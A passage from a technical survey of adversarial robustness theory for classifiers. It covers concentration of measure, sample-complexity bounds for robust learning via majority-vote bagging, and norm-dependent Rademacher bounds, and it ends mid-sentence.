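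Pal and colleagues infer that ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, must be localized, because people still recognize its images after a few pixels have changed. They add that the parameters for human vision are unknown. But when only a few pixels change, the theorem implies almost nothing about how localized the images are.

### The corresponding condition for l_2 changes

An earlier theorem, from *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023), covers l_2 changes. It assumes that the data lie in a ball of radius 1, at least ε from its surface. If a classifier has robust error at most η at radius ε, then for some class, at least 1 − η of the probability lies in a set of volume at most C e^(−dε), where C here is the volume of the region with that label. The proof uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which implies that the outer layer of thickness ε contains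 nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional set.

As d grows, the condition becomes more demanding at a fixed l_2 radius and less demanding at a fixed sparse budget. With d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the l_2 factor is about 10^−34, and a sparse budget of about 248 coordinates gives the same factor. This compares only the formulas, since one theorem measures volume in a ball and the other in a cube. The l_2 proof doesn't carry over to sparse changes because it requires data away from the edge of the domain, and a sparse adversary can move any image to the edge of the cube by setting one pixel to 1.

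Neither condition is useful for a classifier that always gives the same answer. If 95 percent of the images show dogs and 5 percent show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5 percent against every adversary, however the images within each class are distributed.

### Why classes must also be far apart

Localization alone does not make a robust classifier possible, since two classes could occupy the same small set. A distribution can also be both localized and concentrated. Inputs spread evenly over a box with sides of 0.9 in 784 dimensions fill about 10^−36 of the cube, but their coordinates are independent, so Talagrand's inequality still applies in full. If a classifier errs on 1 percent of these inputs, then 95 percent of them are within 78 coordinate changes of an input it misclassifies.

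The sufficient condition in the 2024 paper therefore adds separation. At least 1 − η of each class's probability must lie on that class's own set, and at most γ may lie within 2k changes of the other classes' sets. A classifier with robust error at most η + γ then exists. It outputs a class's label at every point within k changes of that class's set, except where the enlarged sets overlap. If k changes can move an input from its own class's set into an overlap, the input is within 2k changes of another class's set. Such inputs make up at most γ of each class's probability.

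This argument works for any distance, which is how Pal and colleagues state it, and it does not use the sets' volumes. For sparse changes, though, separation forces at least one of the sets to be small. If two sets in the cube are more than 2k changes apart, Talagrand's inequality limits the product of their volumes to e^(−4k²/d). At k = 100 and d = 784, the smaller set fills at most about 10^−11 of the cube.

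A robust classifier does exist for two classes in the cube if every coordinate is below 0.1 in one class and above 0.9 in the other. A majority vote of the coordinates then stays correct even when an adversary changes just under half of them. The coordinates may be independent within each class, which makes each class concentrated, but the concentration argument doesn't apply because it starts from a set of misclassified inputs, and this classifier has none.

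In the 2023 paper's example, one class surrounds a pole of the sphere, at distances distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. The first class has infinite density at the pole, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous. A flat boundary separates the classes, and an adversary with radius 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across it. In high dimensions, almost none of the second class lies near the boundary, so if the classes are equally likely, the robust error is about 5 percent.

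### Measuring concentration on images

Whether concentration limits robustness on real images is an empirical question. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for sets that contain at least a given share of the images but grow as little as possible when all points within the adversary's radius are added. For l_∞ changes, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and took everything outside the boxes as the error set. For l_2 changes, they used unions of balls. They proved that the best set of either kind approaches the true optimum as the number of boxes or balls and the number of images grow together.

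The robust error that concentration forces is at most the measure of any set they find, after that set is expanded. The table compares their results on test images with the robust errors of networks that were designed or trained to be robust and had similar ordinary errors.

| Images and adversary | Error set | After expansion | Network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l_∞ radius 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
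| MNIST, l_2 radius 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ radius 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |

The network in the first row came close to the estimated limit, but the other two did not. These networks date from 2018 and 2019, so the gaps don't measure how close later networks have come.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved on this search by using half-spaces, the sets on one side of a flat boundary, and found sets that grow even less. They estimated that concentration permits robust accuracy above 93 percent on CIFAR-10 at an l_∞ radius of 8/255, up from an earlier estimate of about 82 percent. They conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on the image sets they tested.

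They chose half-spaces because of a theorem about normal distributions. For independent coordinates with variance 1, they prove that among half-spaces, those with a boundary perpendicular to one coordinate axis grow least under l_p changes with p above 2. Such a half-space grows no faster under l_∞ changes than under l_2 changes of the same radius. If a classifier errs exactly when x_1 exceeds 1.645, which happens for 5 percent of inputs, an l_∞ adversary with radius 8/255 raises its error only to 5.3 percent.

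A half-space may be an unrealistic error set, because real classifiers don't fail on every image on one side of a plane and succeed on all the others. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the standard measure of concentration ignores labels. They found that the images leading models misclassify mostly have more uncertain labels than images in randomly chosen sets, and they restricted the search to error sets with this property. This leaves fewer sets to choose from, so it can only lower the estimated limit on robust accuracy.

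### Higher resolution and easier attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the two properties together by shrinking high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changes d but not the subject of each picture. As resolution rose, the volume that each class occupied shrank exponentially. Image classes therefore become more localized in higher dimensions, which weakens the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues.

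The networks nevertheless became easier to attack at higher resolutions, where a smaller l_2 distortion achieved the same success rate, even against networks built to be more robust. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this difference also narrowed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the combination of geometry and data or from the networks' design. Their results are compatible with localization without enough separation, but also with the existence of robust classifiers that training fails to find.

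*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, likewise holds that concentration alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. Some recent work looks for the cause in the networks instead. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional networks of any constant depth with random weights have adversarial examples. Because the weights are random, the theorem does not settle whether training can make such networks robust.

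## How many examples suffice for any perturbation set

Even when a robust classifier exists, a learner has to find it, or something close to it, from m training examples. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation set. Their proof uses an improper learner, and their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in the VC dimension v. Two papers from 2026 reduced this bound to a constant times v, the same order as for learning without an adversary.

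### Where proper learners fail

The counterexample to proper learning extends the earlier class of four hypotheses, each of which labels everything + except a few points of its own. The construction uses 3m inputs, all labelled +, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of m inputs, the class has one hypothesis that labels a point of its own − in each of their perturbation sets. Each hypothesis therefore fails on its m chosen inputs and is robust on the other 2m.

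Now suppose the data are spread evenly over 2m of the 3m inputs. One hypothesis is robust on all 2m. A learner that sees m examples has seen at most half of these inputs and cannot tell which of the unseen inputs belong to the data. A proper learner must return a hypothesis that fails on m of the 3m inputs, so it has to guess which m lie outside the data. Montasser and colleagues prove that for some choice of the 2m inputs, the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

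Merging one such class for each sample size m gives a single class for which no sample size suffices. Each hypothesis assigns the label − to the original inputs of all the other classes, so choosing a hypothesis from the wrong class does not help. The merged class still has VC dimension 1.

The construction works for l_p balls with any p above 0, because infinitely many disjoint balls fit into the space of real-valued inputs and each contains infinitely many points. It also works for sparse sets of any budget from 1 to d − 1, where we can use the inputs (1, …, 1), (2, …, 2) and so on. Changing the last coordinate of one of these inputs to a non-integer gives a point that differs from every other input in all d coordinates. Each perturbation set therefore has infinitely many points that belong to no other set, which is enough even if the sets overlap elsewhere.

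When coordinates must stay in [0,1], only finitely many disjoint balls fit. For 32 by 32 colour images and l_∞ balls of radius 8/255, at least 16^3,072 fit, so the first part of the construction still makes proper learners fail at any realistic sample size.

Proper learners do succeed on some classes. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner succeeds if, for any collection of hypotheses in the class, the class contains one that agrees with their majority vote wherever the majority is large enough. The smaller the majority that suffices, the fewer examples the learner needs. For thresholds on a line, any majority is enough, because the majority vote of several thresholds is the threshold with the median cut-off.

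### The earlier bound

The improper learner from 2019 runs RERM on small subsets of the sample and combines the resulting predictors into a majority vote by boosting, which repeatedly focuses on the examples the vote still misclassifies. It then reduces the number of predictors in the vote. The final predictor is robustly correct on the whole sample but depends on only a few of the examples, and such predictors rarely fail on new inputs. Reaching a robust error of τ takes about v·v*/τ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where v* is the dual VC dimension.

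The dual VC dimension, v*, swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses. It is the largest number of hypotheses for which every possible pattern of answers occurs at some input. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions, one for each pattern of two answers. Three lines make at most seven regions, but three answers have eight patterns. Lines in the plane therefore have v* = 2, while their VC dimension is 3.

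For halfspaces (linear rules) in d dimensions, v = d + 1 and v* = d, so the old bound grew as d². In general, v* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, and some classes reach this maximum. At v = 10 the maximum is 2,047, which makes v·v* about 20,000.

### A bound linear in the VC dimension

In August 2026, Montasser proved that the factor v* is unnecessary in the realizable setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof in September and also found the best possible rate for the agnostic setting. Let R* be the best-in-class robust error and ρ the probability that the learner is allowed to fail. Their theorem says that for every class of VC dimension v, every perturbation set and every distribution, an improper learner's robust error is, with probability at least 1 − ρ, at most

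R* + C ( √(R*·B) + B ), where B = (v + log(1/ρ)) / m.

The constant C is the same for all classes and perturbation sets. In the realizable setting R* is 0, so the learner reaches a robust error of τ with a number of examples of order

(v + log(1/ρ)) / τ.

In the agnostic setting, it comes within τ of the best-in-class error with a number of order

(v + log(1/ρ)) / τ².

The full formula interpolates between the two. If we ignore C and B is 1/10,000, the excess over R* is 0.51 percentage points when R* is 25 percent, 0.11 points when R* is 1 percent, and 0.01 points when R* is 0. Montasser's agnostic bound has an excess of order √((v log² m + log(1/ρ))/m), which includes an extra logarithmic factor and does not improve when R* is small.

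No learner can improve on these orders for all perturbation sets, because ordinary classification already requires as many examples.

### Why a majority vote makes few robust errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their method binomial bagging. In the realizable setting, the learner runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the training sample and labels every point by the majority vote of the resulting hypotheses. A subset drawn uniformly at random includes each example independently with probability ½, so its size follows a binomial distribution.

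The proof counts leave-one-out errors. For each example i, build the vote from the other m − 1 examples and check whether it makes a robust error on example i. Let L be the number of examples with such an error. For each of these, fix a witness z_i, a point in U(x_i) that the vote built without example i mislabels. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove in two counting steps that L is at most 60v.

1. **Many subsets produce many errors.** Half of all subsets omit example i. Since their vote is wrong at z_i, at least half of the hypotheses trained on them are wrong there. So at least a quarter of all 2^m hypotheses mislabel z_i, and an average hypothesis mislabels at least L/4 of the witnesses. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets produce a hypothesis that mislabels L/5 witnesses or more. If fewer did, the average would be below (1/16 + 15/16 × 1/5) L, which is L/4.
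2. **No single pattern of errors can occur often.** By Sauer's lemma, a standard result, a class of VC dimension v can label L points in at most (eL/v)^v ways when L is at least v. Some pattern with at least L/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16(eL/v)^v) subsets. But a hypothesis trained on example i is correct on all of U(x_i), including z_i. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit the same L/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m−L/5) subsets do.

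Comparing the two counts gives

2^(L/5) ≤ 16 (eL/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially in L and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once L reaches 60v. For large v, it already fails at L = 33v.

Since the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, the leave-one-out error rate equals the error rate on a new input on average. The vote's expected robust error is thus at most about 60v/m, or 1 percent with 6,000v examples. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, the learner builds such a vote from each of many initial segments of the sample and predicts the label that most of them choose.

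This proof uses the perturbation set only to choose the witnesses. Once these are fixed, only the VC dimension of the original class matters, however large or oddly shaped U(x) is.

The proof works for a vote but not for a single hypothesis, because a vote errs at a point only if at least half of its members err there. In the counterexample for proper learners, every hypothesis fails on many inputs, but no two hypotheses built for the same sample size share an exceptional point. A vote among any three of these therefore labels every point + and is perfectly robust on that data.

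### When no hypothesis is perfectly robust

A majority vote can err on twice as many examples as its average member. This does little harm when the average error tends to 0, but if the average error tends to 10 percent, the vote's error could be 20 percent. In the agnostic setting, Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore have the learner score each point by the share of hypotheses that vote + on it, and learn the cut-off above which to answer +. The first two thirds of the sample determine the scores, and the last third determines the cut-off.

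To see why a learned cut-off avoids the doubling, suppose we draw the cut-off at random between 0 and 1. The probability of a robust error on an input is then the largest share of wrong votes at any point in its perturbation set. Averaging this share over inputs gives the average robust error of all cut-offs, and the best cut-off has a robust error no higher than this average.

The remaining step is to show that the average share is close to R*. A subset's RERM hypothesis makes no more robust errors on that subset than the best hypothesis for the full sample does. Ordinary VC theory, applied to the fixed witnesses, limits the expected number of additional errors on the omitted examples to order √(vm). Hanneke and Shaeiri refine this step to get the full formula.

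### How many times the learner must run RERM

Running RERM on all 2^m subsets is infeasible for any realistic m, but a random selection of subsets is enough. The resulting hypotheses must approximate the full vote at every input at once, and the number required depends on the dual VC dimension v*. Montasser's learner needs on the order of v* + log(1/ρ) runs, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from an initial segment of the data. The 2019 learner needed about m^v runs. Montasser's runs are also independent, so they can be done in parallel, whereas boosting has to proceed one round at a time.

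The dual VC dimension thus no longer affects the number of examples, but it still affects the number of runs. Montasser proved that this is sometimes unavoidable. For every v and every number of examples m, he constructs a family of classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1. For any learner limited to m examples and v* − 1 runs, some class in the family and some realizable distribution lead to a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. Without an adversary, three runs of ordinary error minimization are enough for an optimal learner.

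The smallest case, v = 1 and v* = 3, shows what goes wrong after two runs. For any two hypotheses that RERM returns, the construction contains two points a and b with the following labels.

| Hypothesis | Label of a | Label of b |
|---|---|---|
| First one returned | − | − |
| Second one returned | + | + |
| All others, including the robust one | + | − |

In new data, a typical + example has a in its perturbation set, and a typical − example has b, so the learner must label a as + and b as −. But the two hypotheses it has seen give a and b the same label, and Montasser shuffles the points at random so that nothing else reveals which is which. The learner therefore does little better than guessing. A third hypothesis would label a and b differently, which would show the learner how to tell them apart.

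This lower bound assumes that the learner knows the class only through the hypotheses that RERM returns. Its proof uses specially constructed finite perturbation sets, so l_p balls and sparse sets may need fewer runs. For halfspaces, v* is only d, and the number of runs is at most of order d + log(1/ρ).

### What this means for the choice of p

The upper bound on the number of examples is the same for every l_p ball and every sparse set. A matching lower bound holds for each l_p ball. If v inputs have disjoint balls and the class labels each ball entirely + or entirely −, in all 2^v combinations, the adversary has no influence and the learner faces an ordinary problem of VC dimension v. The same construction works for a sparse set if k is below d/2, since two inputs that differ in more than 2k coordinates have disjoint perturbation sets. In the worst case over classes and distributions, the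 order of the sample size therefore does not depend on p.

For a particular distribution, an adversary can still greatly increase the number of examples needed for learning. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proves this for normally distributed classes. This is consistent with the worst-case result because ordinary learning on those distributions takes far fewer examples than the worst case.

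The perturbation set also determines the best-in-class robust error, which is the benchmark in the theorem. When sparse changes can be of unlimited size, changing one coordinate can flip the prediction of any halfspace that uses the input, so the best rule in the class is a constant guess. If the two labels are equally likely, the theorem guarantees only a robust error close to 50 percent, which the learner could achieve without any data.

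Using the class of truncated linear rules fixes this. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak coordinates, a truncated sum has a robust error of 18 percent when the adversary can change one coordinate. This class also has a finite VC dimension, because the label of any input depends only on the signs of finitely many expressions that are linear in the weights. With enough examples, a learner that uses this class comes as close as we like to the robust error of the best truncated rule.

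### The cost of computing RERM

Both bagging theorems use RERM as a black box. Montasser points out that his learner is efficient if RERM has an efficient algorithm and v* is not too large. In the agnostic setting, the learner must also be able to check efficiently whether a hypothesis makes a robust error on a given example.

For halfspaces in the realizable setting, RERM is tractable for every l_p ball and for capped sparse sets. The learner must find weights w for which the score of each training example exceeds the worst-case linear change. That change is a norm of w for all of these sets, so the problem is convex. In the agnostic setting, finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is intractable in general, even without an adversary.

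For neural networks, adversarial training only approximates RERM, so the theorems do not cover it. In practice, prolonged adversarial training can raise the robust error on new data while still lowering it on the training data. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether combining adversarially trained networks, as in binomial bagging, would reduce this problem, but they ran no experiments.

### Fixed classes and fixed sets

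Some combinations of class and perturbation set require far fewer than v examples. Halfspaces under uncapped sparse changes are an extreme case. Their VC dimension is d + 1, but only the two constant rules are worth considering, and the number of examples needed to choose between them does not depend on d.

A sparse budget of at least d/2 coordinates has a similar effect on every class, because any two inputs then have an altered version in common. No classifier can therefore be robustly correct on both a + input and a − input. If some hypothesis has zero robust error, all inputs must have the same label, and one example reveals it. This holds even for classes of infinite VC dimension. When inputs are unbounded, no l_p ball of finite radius gives every pair of inputs a common altered version.

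Montasser and colleagues looked for an analogue of the VC dimension for a given class and perturbation set. A natural candidate is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while giving each input's whole perturbation set a single label. This quantity gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed, but they constructed a case in which it is 0 and no number of examples is enough. They also proposed a larger quantity, the robust shattering dimension, which gives a lower bound too, but they could not determine whether it gives an upper bound.

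In 2022, the same three researchers introduced another measure, which does identify the pairs that are learnable at all. Montasser's new theorem implies that this measure is at most a constant times v, as the three had conjectured. No one has yet found a formula for the optimal number of examples for each pair, and Hanneke and Shaeiri list this as an open problem.

### Sparse changes to images with 256 grey levels

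When each coordinate has finitely many possible values, the perturbation set U(x) is finite. Let N be the number of inputs in it. Suppose an adversary can change up to 20 pixels of a 28 by 28 greyscale image in which each pixel has one of 256 values. There are about 2^131 ways to choose 20 of the 784 pixels and 255^20, or about 2^160, ways to change them, so N is about 2^291.

The l_∞ ball of radius 8/255 is much larger. If every pixel value is between 8 and 247, each pixel has 17 permitted values, so N is 17^784, or about 2^3,205.

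Earlier sample bounds depended on N, the maximum number of options an adversary has for each input. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, modelled the problem as a game between a learner and such an adversary. Their bound for the agnostic setting is of order (v·N log N + log(1/ρ))/τ². In 2019, Montasser and colleagues used an improper learner to reduce N log N to roughly log N. Montasser reports that Attias and his co-authors showed in 2022 that a single run of RERM is enough for a factor of log N in the realizable setting. The 2026 theorems remove the factor.

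The table gives the factor by which each bound multiplies v, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic terms.

| Bound | Factor | 20 changed pixels | l_∞ radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attias and colleagues, 2018 | N log N | 10^90 | 10^968 |
| Attias and colleagues, 2022 | log N | 202 | 2,221 |
| Montasser; Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first bound is useless for either adversary. The second is usable, but it requires 11 times as many examples for the l_∞ ball as for the sparse set. The bagging bounds are the same for both sets.

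For proper learners, some dependence on N is unavoidable. RERM is a proper learner, so the 2022 bound implies that when N is finite, no class of finite VC dimension can make proper learners fail at every sample size. But in the counterexample, each hypothesis needs its own exceptional points, and the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A perturbation set with N members therefore allows a construction with about log N inputs. Montasser and colleagues conclude that proper learners sometimes need on the order of log N examples.

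The construction applies to both of these image adversaries. For an adversary that changes 20 pixels, there is a class of VC dimension 1 on which any proper learner with 100 examples can fail in the way described above. For the l_∞ ball, there is such a class even with 1,000 examples. The shape of the perturbation set can therefore still affect how many examples a learner needs if it has to return a member of the class.

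### Competing against a slightly larger ball

Before 2026, one way to avoid the exponential bound was to weaken the learner's goal. In tolerant learning, the adversary can move each input by at most r, but the learner only needs to match the best hypothesis for an adversary with the larger radius (1 + γ)r. A hypothesis that makes few errors at the larger radius is correct on a margin around each perturbation set, which gives the learner some slack.

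This relaxation made the number of examples almost linear in v, but the best bound for balls in d dimensions also included a term of order v·d·log(1 + 1/γ). The factor d·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 1,900 when d = 784 and γ = 0.1, and it grows without limit as γ tends to 0. The new theorems remove this factor and need no tolerance.

They also apply where the geometric assumptions behind some of the earlier results fail. One tolerant learner's bound depends on the doubling dimension, which measures how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball. For sparse changes to real-valued inputs, this dimension can be infinite. In the plane, for example, changing up to two coordinates can reach every point, but changing only one reaches just a cross made of two lines, and no finite number of crosses covers the plane.

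Tolerance can still make the learner simpler. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite work showing that a tolerant variant of RERM succeeds without a vote under additional geometric conditions, and that "almost proper" learners do not need those conditions. Fully proper learners can fail even with tolerance, again on classes of VC dimension 1.

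## How the norm enters bounds for particular classifiers

The bagging theorems give the same order of sample size for every perturbation set because they cover even the hardest distributions for a class with a given VC dimension. Bounds that also use the size of a classifier's weights can be much smaller, and they depend on the adversary's norm.

### The VC dimension of linear rules under attack

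VC theory alone covers robust learning of linear rules. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, credit Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal with showing that an adversary does not increase the VC dimension of linear rules. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which a class can produce every pattern of robust success and failure. For linear rules it is at most d + 1, the same as without an adversary, but it is infinite for some classes whose ordinary VC dimension is 1.

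To prove this, let s be the worst-case linear change for weights w. The rule is robustly correct on (x, y) when y(w·x + b) − s is positive. Take any d + 2 labelled examples. The vectors y_i(x_i, 1) have only d + 1 coordinates, so there are numbers a_i, not all zero, for which Σ a_i y_i (x_i, 1) = 0. By flipping all their signs if necessary, we can make Σ a_i at least 0. Suppose some rule is robustly correct on exactly the examples with positive a_i. Then the sum of a_i (y_i(w·x_i + b) − s) is positive, since no term is negative and at least one is positive. But the sum also equals −s Σ a_i, which is at most 0, so no rule can produce this pattern.

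The argument works for every l_p ball, including those with p below 1, and for capped sparse sets. RERM, a proper learner, therefore comes within τ of the best linear rule's robust error after seeing on the order of (d + log(1/ρ))/τ² examples, where ρ is the allowed probability of failure. For uncapped sparse changes, the adversarial VC dimension falls to 1, because every non-constant linear rule fails on every example.

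### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension of linear rules grows with the number of coordinates, even if good rules have small weights. Rademacher complexity takes the size of the weights into account. It measures how well a class can fit random labels. Give each of the m training inputs a sign σ_i that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the member h of the class whose outputs agree best with these signs. The complexity is the average of the best agreement over all choices of signs,

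R = (1/m) E max_h Σ σ_i h(x_i).

With two inputs on a line, a threshold classifier can match three of the four sign patterns perfectly, so the sum of each sign times the classifier's output is 2. For the fourth pattern, + on the left and − on the right, the best sum is 0. The average over the four patterns is 1.5, and dividing by the number of inputs gives a Rademacher complexity of R = 0.75. With 100 inputs, R falls to about 0.15. Complexity ranges from 0 for a single fixed rule to 1 for a class that can label the inputs in every way.

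For linear rules, h(x) is the score w·x, and what matters under attack is the lowest value of y(w·x) that the adversary can force. Choose a margin γ. A rule's loss on an example is 1 if this lowest score is 0 or less, 0 if it is at least γ, and falls in a straight line in between. With probability at least 1 − ρ, every rule in the class then has a robust error of at most

average training loss + (2/γ) R_adv + 3 √(log(2/ρ)/(2m)).

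Here R_adv is the adversarial Rademacher complexity, which we get by replacing each score in the definition of R with the lowest score.

### The extra term for linear rules

Consider the linear rules without an offset whose weights satisfy ‖w‖_r ≤ W. Under an l_p attack of radius ε with p ≥ 1, the lowest score is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. Therefore

R_adv = (1/m) E max_w ( w·Σσ_i y_i x_i − ε‖w‖_q Σσ_i ).

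Maximizing the two terms separately can only raise the result. The first term gives the ordinary complexity R, because σ_i y_i is as random as σ_i. The second is at most 0 when Σσ_i is positive. When Σσ_i is negative, it is at most εD|Σσ_i|, where D is the largest dual norm ‖w‖_q in the class. Since |Σσ_i| averages at most √m and the sum is negative no more than half the time,

R_adv ≤ R + εD/(2√m).

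This bound is nearly tight. Reversing all the signs reverses the adversary's term, so averaging the two cases shows that R_adv is at least R. A similar pairing gives R_adv ≥ 0.35 εD/√m. Yin and colleagues proved matching bounds of this kind for l_∞ attacks, and Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) extended them to other l_p attacks. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) restates the extended bounds.

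The dimension enters through D, which equals W · max(1, d^(1/q − 1/r)).

| Attack | Weights with l_1 norm ≤ W | Weights with l_2 norm ≤ W | Weights with l_∞ norm ≤ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_p ball, p ≤ 1 | W | W | W |
| l_2 ball | W | W | W√d |
| l_∞ ball | W | W√d | Wd |
| Capped sparse set | W | W√k | Wk |

All balls with p below 1 share the first row because they have the same worst-case linear change as the l_1 ball. The last row follows from the same derivation, with the sum of the k largest absolute weights as the dual norm. D is infinite without a cap.

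Suppose d = 784, W = 1, m = 60,000 and ε = γ = 0.1. An l_∞ attack then adds 0.114 to the error bound if W limits the l_2 norm of the weights, but only 0.004 if W limits the l_1 norm.

The factor √d is consistent with the VC result. In the l_2 case the attack adds (εW/γ)√(d/m), which depends on d and m in the same way as the VC bound. In ordinary learning, small weights can give a bound that does not depend on d, and the attack removes this advantage.

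Yin and colleagues looked for this effect in handwritten digits. They adversarially trained linear classifiers on 1,000 images at three sizes (196, 784 and 3,136 pixels), rescaling the pixel values so that each image kept the same l_2 norm. The gap between robust training and test error grew with the number of pixels. An l_1 penalty on the weights reduced the gap, both for these classifiers and for a four-layer network under a gradient-based attack. A strong penalty can also raise the training error, so a smaller gap does not guarantee a lower test error.

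### Matching the penalty to the attack

The table suggests penalizing the norm dual to the adversary's, which is the l_1 norm for l_∞ attacks. Because the right W depends on the norm, switching from an l_2 limit to an l_1 limit reduces the attack term only if a good rule puts most of its weight on a few coordinates. For example, a rule with 784 equal weights and an l_2 norm of 1 has an l_1 norm of 28, so an l_1 limit just large enough to admit this rule leaves the attack term unchanged.

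Tsilivis and colleagues worked through the cases for l_∞ attacks, assuming that some linear rule w* labels every input robustly. They call a vector dense if most of its entries are of order 1, and k-sparse if only about k are. The table gives the order of each bound, without a common factor of 1/√m.

| True weights | Inputs | l_1 limit | l_2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
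| k-sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

In the third row, the l_2 limit is better even though the attack is in l_∞. In the fourth, the two limits are similar without an attack, but the l_2 bound rises much faster with ε. With the theorem's constants, d = 784, k = 10 and nonzero entries of size 1, the l_2 bound stays lower until ε reaches about 0.36. These are upper bounds, so the actual crossover may lie elsewhere.

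### When the optimizer prefers another norm

A training algorithm can favour a norm even without an added penalty, a tendency called implicit bias. When many rules fit the training data, the algorithm's steps determine which one it approaches.

Tsilivis and colleagues analysed robust training of linear classifiers with an exponential loss and infinitely small steps, on data that some linear classifier classifies robustly. In this setting, gradient descent converges in direction to the robust classifier with the smallest l_2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step, converges in direction to the one with the smallest l_1 norm.

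The difference appears even with one training example. Let the input be (2, 1) with label +, and consider rules without an offset. Coordinate descent gives weights proportional to (1, 0), whose boundary is at an l_∞ distance of 2 from the input. Without a training adversary, gradient descent gives weights proportional to (2, 1), whose boundary is 5/3 away. With an adversary of l_∞ radius ε, it gives (2 − ε, 1 − ε) for ε up to 1 and agrees with coordinate descent for larger ε. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that in general the solutions coincide at the largest radius the data allow, so the choice of algorithm matters most at intermediate radii.

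On artificial data with dense weights and dense inputs, the two algorithms had similar gaps between training and test accuracy when there was no attack. With l_∞ attacks and few training examples, the robust gap was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent. The bounds had predicted similar performance in this case, so they understated the difference.

How a model represents its weights can have the same influence. Suppose we write each weight as w_i = u_i² − v_i² and train u and v by gradient descent. The model can still express the same linear rules, but the smallest value of u_i² + v_i² that produces a given w_i is |w_i|, reached when u_i or v_i is zero. A bias towards small l_2 norm in u and v therefore becomes a bias towards small l_1 norm in w. The proof shows only that training approaches a point meeting the first-order conditions for a minimum, but in simulations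 this model generalized better than the ordinary one.

For networks, the matching norm is harder to identify. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart under l_∞ changes of size ε = 0.2. Sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount, averaged 4.11 percentage points higher robust test accuracy than gradient descent over three runs, although both fitted the training data perfectly under attack. On convolutional networks, gradient descent did better, and its lead grew with larger ε and fewer examples.

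### The best penalty as the radius grows

Bounds cannot show which penalty has the lowest error, because a classifier's error may be far below its bound. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, derived the error itself for normally distributed inputs whose labels come from a linear rule, possibly with noise. They let m and d grow together at a fixed ratio and scaled the radius so that the attack neither vanishes nor overwhelms the data.

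The robust error is the sum of the ordinary error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly until the adversary alters them. If the labels have no noise, the ordinary error is the angle between the learned and true weights divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 18 degrees gives an error of 10 percent. The boundary error depends on this angle and on ε‖w‖_q/‖w‖_2. For l_∞ attacks, an l_1 penalty lowers ‖w‖_q/‖w‖_2 by setting many weights to zero.

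With each penalty at its best strength and a scaled l_∞ radius of 0.2, the l_1 penalty gave lower robust error than the l_2 and l_3 penalties when data were scarce. As the number of examples per coordinate tends to zero, the boundary error vanishes only for l_1. Simulations with 1,000 coordinates agreed with the formulas.

Vilucchio and colleagues also varied the penalty's exponent r continuously, using as many examples as coordinates. The best value moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the attack radius grew. For ellipsoidal perturbation sets, the dual norm again gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage increased with the radius.

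### Deep networks

The most damaging change to a deep network's input has no simple formula, so the derivation for linear rules does not carry over. Yin and colleagues proved that √d must appear for l_∞ attacks. If the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector) is at most S, then R_adv is at least a constant times εS√(d/m). For networks with one hidden layer, they removed the explicit power of d by limiting the l_1 norm of the first layer's weights, but their upper bound then depends on a computable stand-in for the robust loss.

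For years, upper bounds for the true robust loss of deep networks had an extra factor of at least the square root of the dimension or of the network's width. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, removed it. Let s_i be the spectral norm of layer i and a_i the sum of its absolute weights. For ReLU networks and a loss that changes no faster than the output, they bound the gap between robust loss on new and training data by

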